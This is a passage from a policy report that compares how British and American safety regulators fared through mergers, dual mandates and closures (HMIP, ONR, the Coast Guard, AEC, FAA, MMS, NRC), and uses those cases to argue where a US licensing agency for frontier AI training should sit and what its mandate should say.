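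The government then changed its mind. On 1 April 1987, according to The National Archives' *Records of Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution and predecessors*, it moved the air inspectors from HSE to the Department of the Environment. There they joined the inspectors of radioactive and hazardous waste and a new water inspectorate to form Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution (HMIP).

The legal powers took longer. A letter to Margaret Thatcher, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Integrated Pollution Control*, explained that HMIP regulated discharges to air from about 2,000 industrial sites but needed a new statute to handle all forms of pollution together, as it had been created to do. Parliament passed one in 1990, introducing a system called integrated pollution control that gave HMIP control of releases to air, water and land from the most polluting industrial processes. *Policy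 networks and advocacy coalitions*, a study of British pollution policy, reports that these ideas were adopted fourteen years after they were rejected in the 1970s.

Integrated permits lasted, and the EU later adopted a broader version. The EU rules also required applicants to account for their use of energy and raw materials, and covered slaughterhouses and food factories as well as heavy industry. The Institution of Environmental Sciences (2000) expected the number of British permits to roughly double, to over 5,000, by 2007.

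HMIP itself had a poor start because it couldn't fill its posts. The figures below come from Hansard's *Pollution Inspectorate* (1991).

| April of | Authorised posts | Staff in post | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 199 | 133 | 67% |
| 1988 | 183 | 157 | 86% |
| 1989 | 194 | 165 | 85% |
| 1990 | 212 | 172 | 81% |
| 1991 | 248 | 232 | 94% |

Most of the vacancies were for professionals. In October 1989 HMIP employed 103 professional staff and had 28 professional posts empty, according to Hansard (1989). Two senior people had resigned the year before, and another official answer shows that one more resigned in 1989. Low pay was not obviously the cause. According to Hansard (1990), recruits started on at least £18,485, while a survey put the better-paid quarter of chemists at that level on about £17,000, though the survey was two years old. The inspectorate was also reorganising its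 field staff into three regions, which may have made it a less attractive place to work.

Recruitment improved once HMIP had its new powers. More than 1,600 people applied for the inspector posts it advertised in 1991, and by June 1992 ministers had authorised 377 posts. The merger took about five years to produce a bigger inspectorate with stronger powers. The lawyer Andrew Jackson wrote that there were "serious doubts" about HMIP's ability to carry out the 1990 Act.

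### The Environment Agency

HMIP lasted nine years, until the government merged it with the National Rivers Authority in 1996 to create the Environment Agency. *Grinding slow and grinding sure?* (Weale, 1996) traces this process back to the Royal Commission's ideas of 1976. The merger completed the Commission's plan, since one body now regulated factories and looked after the rivers that received their waste.

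But the new agency had many other duties, and it expected its staff to cover much of this work as generalists. In 2000 a committee of MPs recommended that it set up specialist teams for environmental protection instead. According to edie's *MPs say Environment Agency has made little progress in its first years*, the committee also wanted better morale, more training and a more rational pay structure. When the House of Commons debated the committee's report that November, Andrew Bennett, the MP who opened the debate, quickly turned to the flooding of the previous six weeks (Hansard, 2000). The agency is also responsible for flood defence, and ministers are likely to put floods ahead of factory permits while voters' houses are under water.

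The Alkali Inspectorate and HMIP no longer exist, but their function survives, because companies still need a permit to release dangerous gases and an official can still refuse one. The Environmental Chemistry Group regards the Environment Agency as carrying on the inspectorate's work.

### The nuclear inspectors leave HSE

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate also joined HSE in 1975. It kept its name and its specialised job but struggled to hire engineers because nuclear companies paid them more.

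HSE could raise inspectors' pay when ministers allowed it. In 1987 a committee of MPs called for urgent action on recruitment. Hansard's *Nuclear Installations Inspectorate* shows that the government had already added £4,000 to the salary scales for new inspectors since April 1986 and had agreed another £5,000 from that September. But pay fell behind again. Inspectors once refused to work overtime for 18 months in a pay dispute, according to The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears*. A 2006 review found that they earned 10 to 12% less than the market rate, according to *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout* by their union, Prospect.

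By the end of 2008 the government wanted new nuclear power stations but didn't have enough inspectors to license them. Its adviser Tim Stone found that the inspectorate had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228. He recommended paying recruits 25% more (Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*). Ministers raised salaries in 2007 and again in 2008–09, and many more inspectors joined. In 2010 a minister told the Lords that the inspectorate had filled some of its gaps (Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2010)).

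An agency inside a larger body can pay its specialists properly, but it has to keep asking permission. This is a problem when recruits take a long time to train. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011) says that a new inspector needed four years to reach a satisfactory standard. If the Health and Safety Executive waited for a shortage before asking for a pay rise, the shortage would last for years after the rise took effect.

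The government first tried a partial separation. In April 2011 it turned the inspectorate into ONR, an agency with its own board that was still part of HSE. The department's paper gives three reasons why this wasn't enough. ONR could not hold legal powers itself, so for some of its work the minister delegated a power to HSE, which delegated it to ONR. ONR still needed approval from elsewhere in government to recruit, at a time when the civil service wasn't growing. HSE also had a legal duty to consider all its other priorities.

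The chief nuclear inspector's report on the March 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan added an argument about independence, recommending a law that would let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) show it was independent of anyone promoting nuclear energy. ONR left the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and became a statutory body in April 2014. It now has its own legal powers and a chief inspector whose post is established by statute. It recovers its costs from the industry and can set its own pay within government guidelines. Ministers still appoint its chair and approve the choice of chief inspector.

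The department expected independence to cost about £8.7 million a year and to bring benefits of £12.9 million a year, mainly by avoiding delays. Part of the estimated benefit came from assuming that Britain's first new reactor would open a month sooner, in 2018, but no new reactor opened that year. Hiring also remained hard, because independence made it easier to offer competitive pay but did not increase the supply of experienced nuclear engineers. ONR's deputy chief executive told Leftly, in *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*, that ONR was "running just to stand still" despite a "massive" recruitment programme.

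### The taskforce of 2025

A developer of a nuclear power station in England has to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation on safety and the Environment Agency on pollution, among others. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, commissioned by the prime minister and led by the economist John Fingleton, blamed this arrangement for much of the cost and delay. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes "fragmented and duplicative oversight" and proposes a Commission on Nuclear Regulation, which would have the final say on all major regulatory decisions about nuclear projects.

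The government responded to all 47 recommendations in March 2026. In the meantime, it made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) the default lead regulator for the sector, which ONR's *Taskforce update* (2026) calls the first step towards the Commission. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* describes the Commission as settling disagreements that the separate regulators can't resolve, which sounds narrower than what the taskforce wanted. The government also planned to start merging ONR with the regulator of defence nuclear safety by autumn 2026. The timetable is a little unclear. Reed Smith expects the Commission to be fully working by summer 2028, but Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes the Treasury as expecting all the reforms by the end of 2027.

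Appointing a lead regulator is a less disruptive way to fill gaps than a merger. Each body keeps its experts and legal powers, and the developer has one place to take a dispute. But ministers created the Commission to get power stations built faster, so its members may feel pressure to side with whichever regulator asks less of the developer. It is too early to say whether they will.

### Steamboats and homeland security

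After frequent steamboat explosions, the US Congress required hull and boiler inspections in 1838. In 1852 it strengthened the inspection system and required pilots and engineers to obtain licences. The work moved to the Coast Guard as a wartime measure in 1942, and the transfer became permanent in 1946. In 2003 the Coast Guard moved to the new Department of Homeland Security. The legal powers survived both moves, and a passenger ship still can't sail without a certificate.

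The inspectors' expertise fared worse. In 2007 members of Congress and the shipping industry complained that the Coast Guard had neglected inspections since the attacks of September 2001. Its commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, asked James Card, a retired vice admiral who had run marine safety, to investigate. Card interviewed more than 170 people. Professional Mariner reported that he wanted fundamental changes to the programme's leadership, staffing and organisation. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Coast Guard's Casualty Investigation Program Comes Under Fire* (2008), he also found that inspectors and investigators had lost professional competence, and that frequent transfers stopped them from getting to know a technology or a port.

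The transfers happened because armed services usually rotate their people, not because of the 2003 move. Rotation makes officers versatile, but it leaves them poorly prepared for specialized work such as inspecting boilers. If the 1940s merger had kept marine inspection as a separate civilian career, inspectors could have stayed long enough to learn the job. The Coast Guard more or less admitted this when it proposed to hire hundreds of civilian inspectors and retired officers (Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard plans to hire civilians*).

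It is harder to attribute the loss of priority to the merger. Congress gave the Coast Guard many new security duties after September 2001, and would probably have done so whichever department it belonged to. It is also difficult to measure whether ships became less safe. The Office of Management and Budget had told the Coast Guard to make its marine safety data "credible and reliable", and recorded that the Coast Guard had taken no action. Some of the critics were shipowners who complained about slow service and might have been happy with a less demanding inspector.

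Later evidence supports Card, though. In October 2015 the El Faro, an old American steam-powered cargo ship, sank in a hurricane with all 33 people on board. The National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Coast Guard Oversight and Support of ROs* found that the Coast Guard inspector who had examined its machinery was not qualified in steam, although the agency's inspection service began by inspecting steam engines. It also found that the Coast Guard had disbanded the centre of expertise that had helped with such ships. A qualified inspector might not have saved the El Faro.

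In 2018, Congress ordered reports on the training and staffing of Coast Guard inspectors. By then their workload was growing by about 50% because Congress had added towing vessels to their duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Coast Guard’s Need for Experienced Marine Safety Personnel*.

### When is a merger worth it?

The best argument for merging agencies is one the Royal Commission made about pollution, that sensible decisions by several authorities can still produce a bad overall result when each controls only part of the same hazard. HMIP fixed this by putting one official in charge of everything a factory released. A larger body can also share expensive staff, such as lawyers and laboratory scientists, and give a small group of inspectors a minister who will argue for them in cabinet.

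These benefits depend on what the merged bodies have in common. HMIP's inspectors all visited factories to check what came out of them. Boiler inspection has much less in common with guarding ports against terrorists. HSE falls in between because factory and alkali inspectors visited the same sites but protected different people. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) found that the most effective British reorganisations of the previous 30 years had long-term policy or administrative goals. That description fits HMIP, at least after it got its new statute.

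The losses follow a more regular pattern. None of the seven changes abolished the duty to hold a permit, but the ability to judge applications well declined. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, as when a department leaves a vacancy open or moves a specialist to another post and continues to issue permits that look the same as before.

Three agencies are not much evidence for a general rule, especially since two of them joined the same body on the same day and hardly count as separate tests. We also can't know what would have happened without the mergers. Britain had too few nuclear engineers in the 2000s partly because interest in nuclear power had declined around the world for two decades, and an independent inspectorate would have suffered from that too.

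### Protecting a training-licence unit

An AI licensing unit would have good reasons to join a larger department. It would need people who can test a data centre's security by breaking in, understand classified intelligence and defend a licence refusal in court, and a unit of 60 could not employ enough of each. The risk could also move, as pollution does, because a developer could stay under a training threshold by shifting computation from training a model to running it. The unit should therefore be responsible for the internal use and release of models as well as their training, or at least have a say in their use and release.

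Congress could protect such a unit inside, say, the Commerce Department by law. Most importantly, the unit's head should hold the power to refuse a licence. If the Secretary held that power and delegated it, the unit would be in the position of ONR before 2014, and a Secretary who disliked a refusal could take the decision back. The head should serve a fixed term and be required to have technical experience. If Congress wants the Secretary to be able to overrule the head, it should require the Secretary to do so in writing and publish the reasons. The law should also give the unit a duty to prevent serious harm from training runs, which its staff could cite when the rest of the department wants their time for other work.

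The unit needs a budget line that the department can't spend on other things. It also needs its own pay scale, because good AI researchers are even harder to hire than nuclear engineers. Paying its 60 reviewers $400,000 each, far more than an ordinary official earns, would cost $24 million a year. In the earlier example, a ten-day delay to one run would cost its developer the same amount in idle chips. Developers could pay for the reviewers through licence fees and still save money if the reviews were faster. The fees should not depend on how many licences the unit grants, or the unit would lose money by refusing one.

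Reviewers also need to be able to advance without leaving review work. The department could let them rise to senior pay without managing anybody, and exempt them from any rule that rotates staff between offices. Some would still leave for AI companies.

Too much protection also has risks. The alkali inspectors had great freedom for a century and became somewhat overconfident. The Royal Commission found that they could appear "remote and autocratic" to the public they were supposed to serve. An AI unit should therefore report to Congress every year on its vacancies, its refusals and the average experience of its reviewers. A fall in average experience would be an early sign that the unit was starting to process applications without scrutinizing them.

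Some future government will want to reorganise the unit, so the law should set conditions for doing so. Existing licences and hold points would stay in force during the move, and the new body would not take over until it had the legal powers and had filled, for example, 90% of its specialist posts. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution (HMIP) began with a third of its posts empty and took four years to fill more than 90%. In four years, a developer could complete 14 consecutive 100-day training runs.

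## What should the agency's mandate be, and where should it sit?

An AI licensing unit with its own money and experts could still make bad decisions if Congress also required it to help the AI industry grow. An agency that must by law both promote and restrain an industry has a dual mandate. The two duties are usually compatible, since a serious accident hurts the industry too. They conflict over doubtful applications, which are the main reason to require a licence.

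### How a dual mandate distorts decisions

An honest official can still favour promoting the industry over safety. Suppose an extra month of checking would cost $10 million in delayed production and lower the chance of a $20 billion accident by one in 1,000. The check is worth $20 million on average, twice its cost. But the $10 million appears in the agency's figures that quarter, while in 999 cases out of 1,000 the benefit never appears. A manager judged on those figures will skip the check and nearly always seem to have been right.

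Other pressures also push an agency toward approving projects. Legislatures are more willing to fund an office that brings in money than one that slows it down. Staff who help projects along make friends who may later offer them jobs. And it is easier for politicians to ask about a specific project waiting for a permit than about an accident that was prevented.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The same commissioners supervised the staff who developed reactors and those who licensed them. Critics saw the effect of this dual role in a dispute over emergency cooling, the water that should flood a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. In small tests in Idaho, most of the water failed to reach the model core. The AEC adopted interim rules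 in 1971, and at hearings the next year some experts from its own laboratories testified that the rules were too weak.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave the AEC's licensing role to the NRC and its research and promotion roles to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The oil crisis also motivated the split, because President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy. The law did not tighten the test for a licence, which remained adequate protection, according to a commissioner's statement published by the NRC.

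Much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and kept its habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The commission also blamed badly trained operators, a confusing control room and a widespread belief that the plants were already safe enough, none of which a new mandate would have fixed.

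The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) presents the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as an example for AI, arguing that a single federal regulator with clear rules helped American companies lead. That is a reasonable argument for having one regulator, but it doesn't justify having that regulator also promote the industry. The AEC did both jobs for 20 years before Congress separated them.

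### The Federal Aviation Administration

Until 1996, the law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. That May, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, at first assured the public that the airline was safe. Within weeks he asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission, and in October Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. The law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

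Investigators of the ValuJet crash mostly blamed causes other than the FAA's duty to promote aviation. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators dangerously, and ValuJet had failed to supervise the contractor. The FAA had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that kind of cargo hold because it judged them too expensive for the benefit. Its promotional duty may have influenced that judgement, but an agency responsible only for safety might also have considered the cost.

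Removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation did less than supporters had hoped. More than 20 years after that change, in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing's employees, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The FAA still depended on Boeing's engineers because it didn't have enough of its own.

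### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the money and policed safety on the rigs. By 2010 it was collecting $13 billion a year, which was 95% of the department's revenue according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded as its crew finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

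President Obama's commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed the companies first. Workers had misread a pressure test showing that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed. But the commission's co-chairs pointed out in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011) that no federal rule explained how to run the test or what counted as passing. MMS had also approved BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, although a less risky alternative was available.

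The commission also blamed the mandate. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes its finding that "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Over the years, demands for revenue and faster permits made safety a lower priority for the agency.

The commission also considered money, skills and industry opposition important. The agency's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation shrank or stood still for 20 years while deepwater production boomed. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make companies follow a documented safety management system, but the industry objected, and the rule came only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. The White House budget office helped defeat a proposal for fuller accident reporting because it agreed with companies that the reports would cost too much. An agency responsible only for safety would have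 faced the same opponents, though it might have fought harder.

Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy, thinks the dual mandate gets too much of the blame. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his argument that MMS had already separated its revenue collectors, mainly in Colorado, from its regulators, mainly near the Gulf. The two groups even had trouble sending each other production data. The agency's notorious misconduct, including gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships with their employees, was largely among the revenue staff. Carrigan puts more weight on Congress, presidents and the public, who all wanted more oil. In a later chapter, he describes how political and social preferences had moved gradually towards production before the spill.

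This answers the complaint about revenue well, but MMS had another conflict. The Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security explains that MMS's leasing, permitting and enforcement staff all belonged to the same programme. The people enforcing the safety rules therefore shared managers with the people leasing out the seabed, regardless of where the revenue collectors sat.

Carrigan's own figures suggest that mixed duties hurt an agency's performance. According to the Cato Institute's review of his book, *Structured to Fail*, he studied 144 federal agencies using scores that the White House gave to 1,062 programmes between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 32% lower on average than other regulators. The comparison is imperfect, because the executive branch was rating its own programmes and Congress may give combined duties to the agencies with the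 hardest problems, but the gap is large.

### The offshore agencies are back together

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the Minerals Management Service into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The national commission that investigated the spill wanted a stronger separation, with a safety authority established by statute and a director serving a five- or six-year term. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) cites a precedent from mining. In 1977, Congress placed the new Mine Safety and Health Administration in the Labor Department so that Interior would no longer enforce mine safety.

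Congress never passed the statute for offshore drilling. Salazar had split MMS by order, so a later secretary could reverse most of the split the same way. Doug Burgum did so on 10 July 2026 (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). His order puts leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration and leaves revenue collection in a separate office.

The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly blamed the companies and not the structure of the Minerals Management Service. That is true of events on the rig, but it leaves out what the National Commission found about the regulator. Keeping revenue separate also doesn't remove the older conflict between leasing and enforcement, which will share a boss again, as they did in 2010.

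One argument for the merger is that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and regional offices in the same cities. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said that officials had discussed reuniting them ever since the split and that the reason was efficiency, not pressure from oil companies. Walter Cruickshank, who regulated offshore energy for many years, thinks a well-designed merged agency could still focus on safety.

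The National Commission's lead investigator called the plan to reorganize the offshore agencies "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). Huffman and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate. Burgum says he wants more inspectors, but the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%.

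The new agency's early record will worry its critics. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks", but in August the agency proposed relaxing safety rules for exploratory Arctic drilling, including requirements for relief rigs and blowout containment equipment (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The merger may not have caused this, since the proposal carries out an executive order on Alaska's resources that a separate safety bureau would also have received.

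### An agency that refuses too much

A regulator that people blame only for accidents has the opposite bias. Suppose a new AI model would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives, but training it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. On average, the run would save 2,000 lives and kill 100 people. Approval might still be wrong, because a month of extra safety work might remove most of the danger. But an official might refuse even if the chance were 1 in 100,000, because she would lose her job over an accident, while patients who died waiting for the research would never know she was involved.

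Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC had this bias. Before the Vogtle licences of 2012, the NRC had not approved construction of a new reactor since 1978. Weak demand and enormous cost overruns explain much of that gap, but the complaint persuaded both parties in Congress. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. According to the NRC, the act requires its regulation to be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

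The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reports that the agency's lawyers and senior staff recommended different options for the wording. Chair Hanson and Commissioner Marzano each voted to approve the proposal in part and disapprove it in part (*Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, 2025; *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, 2025).

The NRC (2025) announced its revised mission statement on 24 January. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* gives both versions. The old one said the agency licensed and regulated nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The new one says the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, through "efficient and reliable" licensing.

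Defenders of the change argue that not building a reactor also harms people if a coal plant runs in its place. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* describes the purpose of the Act as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy. Defenders can add that the statutory safety standard hasn't changed. In a statement published by the NRC, one commissioner compared the standard to the strike zone in baseball. An umpire has to call a strike on any pitch that passes through the zone, and in the commissioner's view the agency should likewise make its safety finding as soon as an applicant meets the standard, "no more and no less".

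The argument against the new wording is that a mission statement matters most when the standard leaves room for judgement. Another commissioner told the NRC that any member of the public should easily understand from the statement how the agency fulfils its duty to protect health and safety. The new sentence makes this harder because it treats deployment as the way the agency protects people. A reviewer who refuses a design because of doubts about it does not "enable" it. The change also goes beyond wording, since the NRC has told Congress that it is pursuing "agencywide cultural reform".

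Congress's wording, a duty not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, was better than the wording the NRC chose. Congress's version gives applicants grounds to complain about pointless delays without making the number of new reactors a measure of the agency's success.

### Five homes for a training licence

An independent commission would have several members with fixed terms, usually from both parties. Its disagreements would be public, as when the NRC's chairman voted against the Vogtle licences. But a commission can be slow, and its members can share responsibility so widely that none of them is accountable. Kemeny's inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly for this reason. Fixed terms also protect members less than they seem to. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Hanson in June 2025, before his term ended.

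A new department, as in Sanders and Casar's bill, would have a secretary in the cabinet and a budget large enough to hire good people. It would take the longest to set up, and the president could dismiss the secretary for refusing a license the president wanted granted. Officials in a department devoted to one industry might also come to see themselves as that industry's representatives.

The Commerce Department already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. OpenAI has proposed making these tests compulsory before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that proposal, Khan (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The companies would also help develop the methods CAISI used to test them. Khan sees this as a way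 to fill a gap in expertise quickly, but thinks the government could acquire the expertise itself. The larger problem is that Commerce's main job is to promote American business, so a licensing unit there would answer to a department with a dual mandate to promote and regulate the industry.

The Energy Department's laboratories have secure buildings, supercomputers and weapons experts. But the department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, and its laboratories use AI in their own research. Its officials could have to decide whether to license a company's next model while their colleagues were waiting to use it.

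An agency can have a conflict of interest that isn't commercial. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA could not block the release. It probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use the same ability that makes a model dangerous.

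The fifth possibility is an industry body under public supervision. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have suggested one based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. FINRA is a private organisation that brokerage firms must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The members pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

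An AI version of FINRA could pay industry salaries, and its staff would know current methods. But no single firm can easily control FINRA because it has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas Khan counts about five frontier laboratories. Five firms could agree to enforce the rules weakly against one another, or four could use the rules against the fifth. The government would also need its own experts to review license refusals. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court found that a private body probably can't hold that power alone.

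After Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards among themselves, knowing that one bad operator could ruin them all. Graham and Reilly wanted oil companies to create a similar body to supplement government regulation, not replace it. That arrangement would suit AI too. An industry body could inspect routine security and share reports of near misses, while a public authority decided on licences.

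| Home | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Has to hire from nothing | Good from companies; depends on the courts if a president objects | Slow to set up, and votes take time | Public votes, but shared blame |
| New department | Has to hire from nothing, with a bigger budget | Poor from the president | Slowest to set up, then quick | One secretary answers to Congress |
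| Unit in Commerce | CAISI's testers | Poor unless the unit's head holds the licensing power | Quickest to start | Clear if the unit publishes its reasons |
| Unit in Energy | Strong on weapons and secure computing | Poor, since the department also uses and promotes AI | Fairly quick | Secrecy makes scrutiny harder |
| Industry body | Strong and well paid | Poor from companies, better from the president | Quick on standards, slow on disputed refusals | Indirect, through the supervising agency |

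An independent agency with a single head would be the best of these if Congress had several years to build it. Congress may not have that long, so it is sensible to start with a unit in Commerce, built around CAISI's testers, whose head can refuse a licence. The law could then set a date for the unit to become independent, as ONR did after three years inside HSE, though a future Congress could cancel the move.

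### A specimen mandate

Wherever the agency sits, its mandate could be quite short:

> The Agency shall protect people from death, serious injury and large-scale damage caused by frontier AI models, from the start of training onwards. It shall allow a training run, or the next stage of one, only if the developer has given reasonable assurance that the run will not cause such harm. It shall not refuse, delay or restrict a run more than this purpose requires. It may consider a run's benefits when deciding whether a further precaution is worth the burden, but it shall not allow a run that fails the test, whatever its benefits. The Secretary of Commerce shall promote the AI industry and the Secretary of Energy shall support AI research, but neither shall direct the Agency's decisions.

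The first sentence covers theft, escape and misuse, and leaves out discrimination, copyright, lost jobs and what models say about politics. Those matter, but other agencies can deal with them after release, and an agency that could raise all of them would have many reasons to delay a run. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, which covers only catastrophic risks. A narrow mandate is easier to administer, though it leaves harms such as fraud and invasion of privacy to others. Khan also criticises OpenAI for never defining "severe risk". The statute should therefore define "large-scale" numerically, as the FRONTIER Act does.

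The test for approval is based on the NRC's "reasonable assurance" standard, and the burden of proof stays with the developer. The words "or the next stage" mean that the same test applies at every hold point.

The third sentence adapts the ADVANCE Act's rule against unnecessary limits. Outside experts could give it some force by re-examining a sample of the agency's decisions each year, including both refusals and approvals. Officials would then face criticism for holding up a safe run for two months as well as for approving a dangerous one.

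How the agency treats benefits will probably be the most disputed part of its mandate. Suppose that on 20 May the imaginary developer's monitors have missed several planted incidents, but the developer says the model will help cure cancer. The agency must still refuse until the developer fixes the monitors. If the monitors had passed and a cautious official wanted another ten-day test that would add very little, she could count the delay to cancer research and the $24 million of idle chips as reasons to skip it. The FRONTIER Act's test weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, but a promise to cure cancer can outweigh almost anything, and the company would be making it before the model existed.

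Someone in government will promote AI, and the last sentence specifies who. This follows the 1974 split, which put the promotion of nuclear power outside the NRC. If the agency started inside Commerce, the Secretary would both promote the industry and head the department that housed its regulator, so the ban on directing the agency's decisions would need to be enforceable in court. The Secretary could still argue for a quick approval in a letter, which the agency would have to publish.

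## Why do some licensing regimes last while others lapse?

Congress can give an agency a good mandate and later repeal it, let it expire or stop funding it. Estimates of how often American agencies close vary widely. Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal* (1976) compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 had closed, about 15% of the 1923 group. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) studied 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them (59%) had closed by the end of 1997.

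### How to count a dead agency

Much of the gap comes from the samples. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists, so he missed many short-lived agencies. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year, of which five close after five years and five never close. After 50 years it has 250 permanent agencies and 25 short-lived ones that have not yet closed. A researcher who lists those 275 and returns much later will find that only 9% have closed, although half of all agencies founded close.

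Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Agencies created before 1933 were more likely to be based on a statute, which makes them harder to abolish.

Survival rates also depend on what counts as closure. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, its place and some of its functions in a reorganisation, even if the rest of its work continued elsewhere. He excluded agencies that only changed their name or moved whole to another department. Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but gave its remaining work to a new board. By this test, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution closed in 1996, although its permits remained in force. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on. A licensing requirement therefore probably has a better chance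 of lasting than the agency that runs it, but neither study measured how much better.

### What shortens an agency's life

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied 398 federal agencies, leaving out those that Congress or a president had meant to be temporary. The risk of closure began low, peaked between five and 12 years depending on the method, and then fell. Political scientists had previously thought the risk was highest at the start, before an agency had won political supporters. Carpenter and Lewis's explanation is that closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen it fail a few times. They did not test whether closures followed failures. But their theory also predicts fewer closures when the government is short of money, because closing an agency costs money at first, and they did find fewer closures in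 years with large deficits.

Lewis found that elections strongly affect whether agencies survive. About 4% of the agencies in his data closed in an average year. The risk was 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, which would raise a 4% risk to nearly 7%. The risk rose most when complete control of government passed from one party to the other. That change raised it by 236%, to about 13%. Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to close as those that a president or a department had set up. In Britain, similarly, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had founded, whether or not those agencies had met their targets.

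Design also matters. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, against 25% for other agencies. He assumed that the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a bell curve, so that the chance of lasting t years is:

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, σ is 1.39, and μ depends on the agency's features. An agency with a 48% chance of lasting 50 years has a μ of about 3.84, which implies an 87% chance of lasting ten years. For other agencies, the ten-year chance is about 69%.

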